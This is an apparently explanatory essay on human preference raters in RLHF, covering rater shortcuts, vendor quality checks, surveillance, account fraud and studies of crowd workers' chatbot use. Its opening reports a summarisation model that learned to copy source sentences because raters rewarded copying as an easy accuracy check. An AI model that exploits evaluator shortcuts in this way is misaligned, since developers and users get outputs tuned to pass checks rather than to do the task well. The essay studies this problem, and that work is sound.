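OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in 2019, when it trained a language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Raters from the vendor Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time, and OpenAI used 60,000 of these choices for each type of text.

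The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original to the model's summaries.

Raters had a sensible reason to reward copying, because their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a sentence taken straight from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

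But this doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. Someone who recognises a sentence from the article doesn't need to check it, so raters who looked mainly for copying could work fast. The model then learned to produce summaries that were easy to check.

The way the researchers collected labels made the problem harder to catch. They requested new labels throughout the model's training, which paused whenever too few had arrived, so Scale had to return them very quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues don't report whether Scale paid by the task or by the hour, so it's unclear whether per-task pay encouraged the shortcut.

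OpenAI changed much of this for its next summarisation project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid raters an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. They sent out the work in large batches, so model training no longer had to wait for each new label. Raters first went through paid training, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours and occasionally discuss disagreements by video call.

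The researchers deliberately slowed raters down by having them write what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that raters might have missed once they had read the post and knew what the summary was supposed to say. Raters still had to work fast enough, because the researchers retained only those who met a minimum standard for both speed and agreement.

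Did the raters' judgments improve? The raw agreement rates of the two projects aren't comparable, since guessing gives 25% agreement when people choose from four summaries and 50% when they choose from two. A simple correction is

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies it to the figures for Reddit summaries, with the corrected value in brackets.

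| Project | Researchers with each other | Raters with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 61% (0.48) | 38% or 46% (0.17 or 0.28) |
| 2020, better of two | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

The 2019 paper reports 46% agreement between raters and researchers in the main text and 38% in an appendix. Both figures are much lower than the researchers' agreement with each other. In 2020, raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed among themselves. The 77% figure comes from a subset of comparisons that the researchers had labelled most often. They estimated 73% for the whole training set, which is still a large improvement on 2019.

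The researchers changed the instructions, training, feedback and timing all at once, so the result can't be credited to hourly pay alone. Teaching raters to match the researchers also raises agreement whether or not the researchers have good taste. And the raters may still have been influenced by length, which is easy to see. The larger of the project's two main models wrote longer summaries than people did, and raters preferred the model's summaries about 70% of the time. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, this fell to about 65%.

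### Could strain push many raters the same way?

Long hours and upsetting material might affect judgment even without a time limit. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who work under sustained strain come to prefer different responses. They call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data from raters.

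Their proposal changes one assumption in the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score. They let the score depend on the rater's state *s*, meaning their mood, attention and ability to manage their emotions at the time:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A(s)-r_B(s))}}$$

The same person could then prefer response A when rested and response B after a week of distressing tasks. The reward model learns from judgments averaged over whatever states the raters were in. If strain shifted raters' judgments in different directions, much of the effect would cancel out over many labels, but a shift shared by many raters would remain.

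Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favor responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and stay with the emotion longer before suggesting what to do. For example, a strained rater might want the reply to the panicking presenter to dwell on the panic, while a rested one would welcome the suggestion to do one quick run-through. Chatbots trained on strained raters' labels would become unusually validating when people are lonely or in crisis, but would change little when someone asks for a recipe.

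Raters might bring the strain with them from content moderation, if vendors move people between the two kinds of work, or they might develop it from disturbing prompts they meet while comparing responses. In Alba's report, some staff said they had come across war footage, child sexual abuse material and hate speech while assessing the quality of Google's products. Accenture workers who wrote responses for Bard also spent a short period reviewing obscene and graphic prompts. Better pay does not prevent every kind of strain. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, reported that four people who had worked for Uber's AI training business earned more per hour than in similar earlier jobs, but contractors there complained of chaotic scheduling.

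None of this shows that anyone's preferences changed. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. A chatbot could also seem emotionally intense because the company wanted it that way, for example, or because users read feelings into its replies. Time limits are a more plausible way for working conditions to push many raters in the same direction, because everyone on a project may face the same timer. The copied summaries show how a shortcut shared by enough raters can shape a model.

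A test for strain would also have to allow for people's ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. People would match their earlier choices at that rate if they picked their usual favorite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). You can therefore tell almost nothing about a rater's state from a single changed answer.

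Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for a steady drift instead. They predict that a rater's preference for validating responses will grow with the amount of distressing content they have seen. If labels stay stable after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and chatbot version, the hypothesis becomes less likely. To check this, researchers would need records of who made each label and what that person had worked on beforehand, and those records belong to the developers and their vendors.

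## What do vendors' quality checks measure?

Vendors can record whether a rater's choice matches somebody else's, how long the rater took, how often the mouse moved, and whose identity document belongs to the account, but they can't see whether the rater weighed the two responses before choosing one. They use these records to decide who gets a bonus, more work or a ban. Raters can improve most of these measures by being careful, but there are often ways to improve them with less effort.

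### How many labels would expose a guesser?

Suppose a vendor compares a rater's labels with reference answers. It wants a pass mark that only 5% of coin-flippers reach but 80% of careful raters do. If a careful rater matches the reference with probability *p*, a standard approximation for the number of labels to check is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

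Here 0.5 is the coin-flipper's chance of a match, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%.

When one response is plainly better, a careful rater might match the reference 95% of the time, so the vendor needs only five labels to distinguish that rater from one who picks at random. If the vendor requires all five to match, a rater picking at random passes 3% of the time and a careful rater 77%.

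Raters are much harder to check on comparisons like the panicking presenter. If 60% of people prefer the warm reply and the reference is the majority's choice, a careful rater matches it only 60% of the time. The vendor then needs about 150 labels to check a rater, with a pass mark of around 57%. A rater who spends six minutes on each comparison completes 400 in a 40-hour week, so the vendor would have to check more than a third of that week's comparisons.

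Even that assumes the vendor knows which reply most people prefer. If the reference is one other person's choice, a careful rater matches it 52% of the time, and the vendor needs nearly 3,900 labels, or almost ten weeks of the rater's work. Real projects mix easy and hard pairs, so the number needed will usually fall between these extremes.

### Gold questions

Vendors can avoid ambiguous cases by using gold questions with an obvious answer. Raters may earn a bonus for answering these correctly or lose access to the project for getting them wrong. In their paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues say the right answer has to be almost certain, or the vendor will punish honest disagreement. The question also has to look like an ordinary task, or raters can save their attention for the tests.

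The researchers suggest using an existing reward model to find candidate pairs. The vendor keeps the pairs where the model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%, and human experts then remove any bad ones. The researchers tested the first step on six preference datasets. On most of them, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions. One of the six, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments, so a match there only means that two AI models agreed.

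Their Prolific experiment also compared two versions of the same gold questions. Half of the 90 participants saw the disguised version. The other half saw the same pairs with a note identifying each as an attention check and stating which response to select. The table shows how often participants chose the expected response on the other seven pairs.

| Version of the gold questions | People who passed | People who failed | Difference |
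|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised as ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labelled as an attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but with 45 people in each half, the extra four points could well be chance. The labelled version also tested whether participants followed the note rather than how well they judged safety. In one pair, the note told them to select a reply that explained how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, although their general instruction was to pick the safer response.

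With only two gold questions, a rater who guesses at random passes a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, partly because a small set is easier to attack. Raters who repeatedly see the same pairs could learn the answers and share them.

A larger set would still consist of easy pairs. Someone who skims can often spot an obviously worse response, so a good score shows that the rater looked at the responses but is little evidence of how they judge responses that are close in quality. The Prolific experiment can't show this either, because its seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers.

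### Agreement checks

In an agreement check, the vendor favors raters who most often match the others, so it doesn't need an answer key. But a mismatch often isn't a mistake, which weakens the case for this check. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives an example from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with two answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both trace the bed from simple ancient platforms to modern mattresses. Liu and colleagues thought it unclear which was better, so attentive raters could easily disagree.

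Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each pair of replies in a set, and one rater sincerely prefers the less popular reply every time, perhaps because they find warm replies patronising.

| How the rater chooses | Chance of matching another rater |
|---|---|
| Picks whatever most people prefer | 60% |
| Flips a coin | 50% |
| Sincerely prefers the less popular reply | 40% |

A rater who sincerely disagrees with the others scores worse than one who never reads the responses. If pay depends on the score, the rater who disagrees earns the most by guessing what the others will choose.

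Suppose half the dissenters start recording the majority's choice instead of their own. The recorded split moves from 60–40 to 80–20, and two raters picked at random agree 68% of the time instead of 52%. The vendor's quality figures improve, even though the labels have become a less accurate record of what people prefer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores grows from 0.41 to 1.39.

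Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer is paying for. Project Lily's rules forbid the chatbot from claiming human experience, so a rater who rewards such a claim has made a mistake, and other raters' labels can help reveal it. But a developer that uses labels to sample people's opinions can't treat minority opinions as errors. Peer prediction methods try to score raters without rewarding them for guessing the popular answer.

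Raters can also agree often because they take the same shortcut. If most raters on a summarisation project pick whichever summary copies sentences from the article, a rater who checks the facts instead will agree with the others less often.

### Review by other contractors

Some vendors pay more senior contractors to check a sample of the labels. The reviewer's judgment can determine whether a rater stays on the project, which gives the rater a reason to learn the reviewer's preferences. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents that the vendor Scale AI had left open to anyone with the link. They included spreadsheets that classified contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and some people had been "mistakenly banned".

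How much can a reviewer learn from a sample? Liu and colleagues describe a rater by a single number, *η*, the share of comparisons that get the rater's full attention. On the rest, the rater flips a coin. The chance that the rater and the reviewer agree is then

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where *c* measures how clear the pairs are and how closely the reviewer's preferences follow everyone else's. For a reviewer who always picks the majority's choice, *c* is 0.9 on pairs that split people 95 to 5 and 0.2 on pairs that split them 60 to 40. A rater who pays attention half the time agrees with this reviewer on 72.5% of the clear pairs and 55% of the close ones. A fully attentive rater agrees on 95% and 60%.

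The researchers also calculated a limit on how well any reviewer could detect inattention, even one who knew exactly what share of people preferred each response. On three of the four preference datasets they tested, the vendor would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater to tell a fully attentive rater from a less attentive one with reasonable confidence. The fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, required far fewer. On the other three, a weekly verdict on a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week would require reviewing 10% to 50% of them, which is impractical. A company that could afford so many expert judgments could have the experts do the rating, but it would still need a way to check their work.

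MTurk calculates a worker's approval rate from reviewers' verdicts, and employers use that rate to filter workers. A 99% threshold excludes beginners more easily, because one rejection in 50 tasks leaves a worker at 98%, while someone with 5,000 tasks can have 50 rejections and still meet it. The filter therefore selects partly for experience. Respondents told Huang and colleagues that it also gives workers a reason to avoid employers who reject a lot of work. Presumably it also gives them a reason to avoid tasks where an honest answer might look wrong.

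### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose comparing raters with themselves. The vendor slips some pairs into the work a second time and records how often the rater makes the same choice. They call this self-consistency monitoring, and its appeal is that a sincere minority view doesn't count against anyone. The chance of a repeated choice is

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

where *δ* allows for attentive people who change their minds. In their main calculations of how well contracts work, the researchers set *δ* to 0.02, so a fully attentive rater repeats 99% of their choices. The method also did well in simulations with less consistent raters, and they tried values of *δ* up to 0.20, which means 90% consistency.

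Real people may be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If they were fully attentive, *δ* would be 0.64. By the formula at the start of this section, a vendor would need about 46 repeated pairs to tell such a rater from a coin-flipper, compared with about 4 if attentive raters were 99% consistent. That is still fewer than 150. The 68% is a rough figure because it comes from just 75 comparisons. A shorter wait would probably raise it, but raters might then remember their first answer.

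A bigger weakness is that raters can be consistent without being careful. A rater who always picks the longer response will make the same choice both times and get a perfect score, while an attentive rater who sometimes reconsiders will score lower. The mathematical model excludes this case by assuming that careless raters choose at random. Raters in a hurry are more likely to go by length or confident wording than to choose at random, so the method could miss the kind of carelessness that time pressure encourages.

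### Bonuses tied to checks

A vendor can tie raters' pay to the results of its quality checks. Liu and colleagues compare two simple contracts. A two-level contract pays a bonus if the rater passes enough checks, for example $50 for at least 90 consistent answers out of 100. A linear contract adds a fixed amount for each passed check, for example 50 cents.

They measure both against an ideal in which the company can observe a rater's attention directly and pay for exactly as much as it wants. A real company does worse because it sees only *n* noisy checks. The researchers proved how fast its loss shrinks as it adds more of them:

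$$\text{two-level: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n \log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \frac{1}{I\,n}$$

These expressions give the loss up to a constant factor, and *I* is how much information one check provides about the rater's attention. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the loss to a hundredth under a linear contract but only to about a fourteenth under a two-level one. They also proved that no contract can improve on the linear contract's rate.

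The two-level contract does worse because raters settle slightly above the threshold, where a few unlucky checks can still cost them the whole $50. Near the threshold, a little more attention greatly improves the chance of a bonus, but well above it, extra attention makes hardly any difference. Under the linear contract, an unlucky check costs 50 cents. Raters who dislike risk want to be paid for taking it, and that money comes out of the company's budget. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract could reach the ideal with any number of checks.

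These results describe what happens as the number of checks grows, so they don't prove that a linear contract is better for a vendor that makes only ten. In the paper on gold questions, Liu and colleagues also say the two-level contract has an advantage, because its pass mark gives the company clearer control over how attentive raters are.

The quality of the check can matter more than the contract. The formula for the information in one check is

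$$I = \frac{c^2}{1-c^2\eta^2}$$

with 1 − *δ* in place of *c* for repeated pairs. Take a rater who is attentive 94% of the time, close to the best level in one of the researchers' examples. If attentive people are 99% consistent, a repeated pair gives about 160 times as much information as comparing a label with the majority's choice on a 60–40 pair. If they are 68% consistent, it gives only about 3.5 times as much.

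Liu and colleagues tested self-consistency monitoring and these contracts only on simulated raters, who were either attentive or random, as they had assumed in their model. They used real datasets only to estimate how divided people are on each pair. The estimates came from reward models for two of the four datasets and from GPT-4's scores for a third, UltraFeedback.

### Activity tracking

Activity trackers record how a person uses a computer, which is less closely related to the judgment the developer is buying than whether labels match. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of his feature, describes the experience of Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor. A program called Insightful timed his work to the second and monitored what he did on the computer. Mercor could dock his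 pay for time the program classed as unproductive, and if he didn't type for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working.

Chris worried that Mercor would remove him for being slow, so he switched the time tracker off while he read the instructions. When he ran over the time limit on a task, he stopped the tracker and finished the task unpaid. The records therefore understated how long his work took. A manager who relied on them could conclude that the time limit was longer than necessary and shorten it. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that the time allowed shrank as projects went on.

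The companies say they need this software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. But one retail expert whose time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half switched Insightful off and asked chatbots for help. This worker and Chris mainly did writing tasks. A tracker that detects typing would be even less suitable for someone comparing responses, since most of that work is reading.

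Employers sometimes set a minimum time instead, to catch people who rush. In the MTurk survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of respondents said they filled the extra time with other things, and 22.4% said an employer had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. One worker wrote on Reddit that, after completing a survey that threatened to reject "speeders", they made lunch and checked some messages before submitting it. Time limits therefore encourage people to record less time than they worked if there is a maximum, or more if there is a minimum, so the recorded time doesn't show how long they spent thinking.

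Tracking on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers, may go further. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about it in four European countries. *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the data could be turned into a video replay of a whole session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

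A replay could show that someone never scrolled down to the second response, which is evidence of carelessness, but not whether a person who did scroll down was thinking. Raters may also not know which of these signals affect their work, which would leave them guessing whether to be faster, slower or more careful. The Communications Workers of America report lists unclear evaluation metrics among the problems data workers face, and Longreads quotes Dzieza on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

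### Spam in Scale AI's Bulba project

Checks also need enough people to carry them out. Scale's Bulba Experts program was supposed to provide Google with specialists to help train its AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

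The reported failures began with recruitment. Clients wanted people with particular degrees, but a former manager who reviewed contributors' work said that nobody verified the degrees or ran background checks. The manager also recalled that the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. There were too few reviewers to catch them all, so many spammers were paid for nonsense. Some of the spammers Scale caught came back using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a computer's location.

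In response, staff received memos and guidelines with instructions to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". *AI Management* (2025) quotes a passage in which Inc. had raised the question of whether spam affected Google's data. Scale's reply is compatible with much of what the former contractors described, because a vendor can pay for spam and still remove it before delivery. The documents show that Scale knew about the problem and tried to deal with it. Judging how well it succeeded would require knowing how much of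 the delivered work Google found unusable, which neither company appears to have published.

The descriptions of gibberish and machine-written reasoning suggest that much of the spam was in written work, so Bulba is weaker evidence about preference labels. A paragraph of nonsense is also easier to notice than a careless click. Huang and colleagues found that open-ended text answers were the easiest way to spot spammers in their survey, and noted that the same people might go unnoticed in a rating task.

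### Who is behind the account?

Excluding whole countries removes careful workers along with spammers, and it gives both a reason to hide where they are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market that helps them do so. To open an Outlier account, a person supplies a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. If the account passes, the vendor knows that someone with suitable papers was willing to open it, but not who will do the work.

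AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as buyers and sellers of accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. One trader with a Kenyan phone number wanted a Spanish resident's details to set up an account, and claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work. He connected through a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. Platforms can recognise and block commercial VPNs because their IP addresses are well known, but a home IP address in Spain looks normal.

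Some traders sell accounts. One asked for $70, then $30 more, then $50 more, and the reporters gave up without receiving anything. Other account owners keep the account and split the earnings with the person who does the tasks. When the reporters advertised a 40% share for the worker, a Kenyan who said he used a Canadian account replied that its owner gave him 50%. At a 40% share, if the account pays $35 an hour, the worker gets $14. If a vendor raises its rates to encourage care, much of the increase may therefore go to an account owner who never sees the responses.

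The people in these chats had reasons to exaggerate, and the reporters couldn't confirm most of their claims. The chats also don't show how many Outlier accounts are rented. Outlier didn't answer the reporters' specific questions, but said every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts using "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection". One man who ran a team of workers in Kenya complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests these measures catch at least some of the trade.

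Scale has since tightened its checks. In *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, Ukoh (2026) reports that Nigerian freelancers quietly got around Outlier's location restrictions for months before TikTok creators began posting step-by-step guides. Thousands of new accounts followed. Outlier then demanded strict proof of identity and location, which locked out experienced annotators as well as newcomers. According to the noyb complaints, workers must also send videos of their faces to a verification company, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. Repeated checks make it harder to sell an account, but an owner who rents one out can still take the face test and hand the account back to the renter.

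A worker using a rented account may still label carefully. The Kenyan worker with the Canadian account said he had to submit good work to keep it, because platforms suspend accounts for poor quality. That gives him much the same incentive as a legitimate rater. But his labels would mislead a developer who wanted to know what Canadians prefer. Workers using their own accounts may also misreport their backgrounds. Among the MTurk workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues, 52% said that questions about age led them to answer untruthfully, and 32% said the same about education.

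## How many paid raters use language models to do the work?

Identity checks don't stop a rater from pasting the task into a chatbot and submitting its answer. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often this happens when people are paid to compare chatbot responses. Researchers' estimates for other kinds of online work range from 1% to more than 80%. Some studies counted people who had ever used a language model and others counted pieces of work, which gives very different numbers. The studies also covered different tasks and platforms.

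### Summarising medical research

One of the first estimates came from MTurk, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper from about 400 words to about 100, a task the researchers expected to take four minutes. They chose it partly because it takes a person a lot of effort but is easy for a chatbot. Around June 1, 2023, 44 workers wrote 48 summaries, and the researchers kept 46 after removing duplicates.

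The researchers trained a classifier, a small language model, to estimate the probability that each summary came from ChatGPT. They trained it on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed, and on others that they generated with ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time on examples it had not seen. But those examples were written entirely by people or entirely by ChatGPT, and a worker might instead edit a chatbot's draft or ask a chatbot to polish their own.

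A month later, on July 3, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific, at £9 an hour (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They used a similar classifier and estimated how common language model use was from its probabilities in three ways.

| Platform | How the researchers counted | Estimated share written with a language model | 95% interval |
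|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, 46 summaries | Probability above 50% | 46% | 31–61% |
| MTurk, 46 summaries | Probability above 98% | 33% | 20–45% |
| Prolific, 168 summaries | Probability above 50% | 33.3% | 25.9–40.1% |
| Prolific, 168 summaries | Average of all the probabilities | 35.2% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Prolific, 168 summaries | Probability above 50%, corrected for the classifier's known error rates | 35.4% | 27.8–43.0% |

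Later papers often quote the MTurk result as "33–46%". The two figures come from two different cut-offs and are not a margin of error. With only 46 summaries, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier didn't use, to check its results. On MTurk, 41 of the 46 summaries involved some pasting. The classifier labelled the other five human-written, as expected if workers who used ChatGPT pasted its output. But at the stricter cut-off it labelled 31 of the 46 human-written, so five summaries picked at random would all have that label about 12% of the time. Many workers also pasted passages from the abstract and rearranged them, so pasting alone is weak evidence that a worker used a language model.

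The Prolific records are more convincing. Workers copied text for 53% of the summaries. The classifier marked 55% of these as machine-written (about 49 of 89), compared with 9% of the rest (about 7 of 79), and this gap is far too large to be chance. The seven could be classifier errors or the work of people who retyped a chatbot's answer.

The preprint and the published article give different sizes for the Prolific sample. In the 2025 *Communications of the ACM* version of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro mention 161 workers in the main text but 168 summaries in the methods section. They don't explain the change, and all the percentages are the same as in the preprint. Since 56 out of 168 is 33.3%, and no whole number out of 161 gives that figure, the percentages almost certainly describe the original 168. The discrepancy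 hardly matters, because 56 out of 161 would still be about a third.

These workers had no instructions about AI, so those who used it weren't breaking a rule. A follow-up study three weeks later, mainly about preventing AI use, estimated that use at 27.6% among Prolific workers who faced no restrictions.

### What workers say, and where they work

In a survey published in 2025, Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of the Prolific participants they asked had used language models to answer open-ended questions. According to *AI in Surveys*, a blog post about the research, there were around 800 participants, and most of those who used AI did so only occasionally. Fewer than 10% said they used it often. The 34% includes everyone who had ever done this, so the share of answers that came from a chatbot could be much lower. The most common reason for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts.

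Usage also varies widely by platform. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers at two points in time on MTurk, Prolific and Clickworker, another marketplace for small tasks. Workers on MTurk reported much more AI use than those on the other two platforms, and reported use did not change between the two surveys.

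Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found the same gap when they tracked what participants did. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms, with the same entry requirements and the same pay of $1.25. They recorded typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for every open-ended question, and anyone who admitted to using AI.

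The study flagged four of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%). By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with true rates of about 3% to 19% on Prolific and 71% to 91% on MTurk, so the gap is real even though neither figure is precise. In a ten-minute version on Prolific with more questions requiring written answers, the study flagged only one of 50 participants.

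Everyone on Prolific denied using AI, although the researchers had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay, so self-reports would have missed the four people there who used it. On MTurk, 39% admitted it. The MTurk figure may also reflect organized fraud more than ordinary workers' behavior, because 41% of participants there came from closely related internet addresses. A group running many accounts from one place, like the account traders who offered access to Outlier, could produce that pattern.

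Other estimates for written survey answers fall between these extremes. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022 than in earlier ones. Xu and Malkin put that paper's estimate for the later surveys at roughly 30% of open-ended responses. The earlier surveys help check the detector, because if it flagged just as many answers from before ChatGPT, it would be picking up something other than ChatGPT use.

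### Evidence from chat histories

All these estimates rely on people's honesty or on indirect signs of AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) instead compared what people had typed into ChatGPT with the times when they were working on Prolific studies.

The researchers invited 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had already donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study. Of these, 408 uploaded usable records of their Prolific work, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. For 12,564 of the submissions, the worker had messaged ChatGPT while the study was under way. The researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had answered part of the study or contributed materially to an answer in those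 exchanges. One researcher labelled a random 100 of these submissions by hand, and the labels matched the model's for 88% of them.

The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. They asked about a fifth of the workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing their individual answers. Each person saw two lists of harmless statements, such as that their last study had involved watching a video, and reported only how many on each list were true. One of the lists also included the statement about using AI. If the average count for a list is 1.20 without that statement and 1.34 with it, about 14% of people must have counted it as true.

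| What the researchers measured | Among | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, when asked directly, to having used AI on a study | 504 workers | 11.3% | 8.7–14.3% |
| Had used AI on a study, according to the list experiment | 1,996 workers | 14.2% | 9.7–18.7% |
| Had ChatGPT's help on at least one submission | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 68.4% | – |
| Had ChatGPT's help on at least 2% of their submissions | The same 408 | 13.5% | – |
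| Submissions completed with ChatGPT's help | 712,930 submissions by the 408 | 1.00% | 0.72–1.32% |

Both figures come from the same 408 people: 68% is the share who have ever used a language model for the work, and 1% is the share of the work done with one. They had completed about 1,750 submissions each on average, so someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years counts fully toward the first figure and hardly at all toward the second. The second figure matters more to a developer buying labels.

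The 68% also suggests that workers under-report their use. In a follow-up survey, 63% of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of them had used it on a study, as among the donors, those users alone would make up 43% of all respondents, about three times the share who reported it under either method of asking. Some workers may have forgotten a single use. The 68% may also be too high, because each donor had an average of 31 submissions that overlapped with a ChatGPT message, and one misclassification by the model is enough to count a non-user as a user.

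Only 11% admitted to using AI in 2026, compared with 34% in the earlier Prolific survey, and this difference is harder to explain. The later question was broader, so more people should have said yes. The two surveys recruited different samples, which may explain some of the difference. Workers may also have become more reluctant to admit using AI, but the list experiment gave no clear sign that they were hiding much from the researchers.

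Twenty-one of the 408 workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions falls from 1% to 0.4%. Workers who used ChatGPT more in general also used it more on studies, but those who completed more studies a day were no more likely to use it on any given one. The rate did not clearly rise over the three years, although ChatGPT improved greatly in that time.

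Assistance was more common on submissions that took longer and on those that paid more. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that better pay alone keeps people from handing the work to a language model. Workers who used assistance also had little risk of losing pay, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the same share as for the others.

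The true rate on Prolific could be higher or lower than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, so they could have missed use of other AI services, and 76.5% of the donors used another one more than once a month. But they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who are presumably more likely to use it on a study than people who rarely use it, so the rate among all Prolific participants could be lower. The donors could also have been unusually honest, which would make the estimate too low, though they had donated their chats months before anyone asked for their Prolific records.

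The 1% figure and the one-third figure from 2023 are compatible. The first is an average over all kinds of studies, most of which give people little reason to use ChatGPT, while the second comes from a task that the researchers chose because a chatbot can do it easily. Neither figure covers software agents that complete a whole study on their own. Sehgal and colleagues cite research estimating that these agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

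### What researchers notice

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from online workers, 44 said they had observed language model use in their data.

This 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers or answers. A researcher needs to notice only one case to be counted. Even if only 1% of answers were machine-made, independently of each other, a study with 200 answers would have an 87% chance of containing at least one. Among researchers who had done this kind of work for more than five years, 60% had observed language model use. They have had more chances to encounter it and may be better at recognising it.

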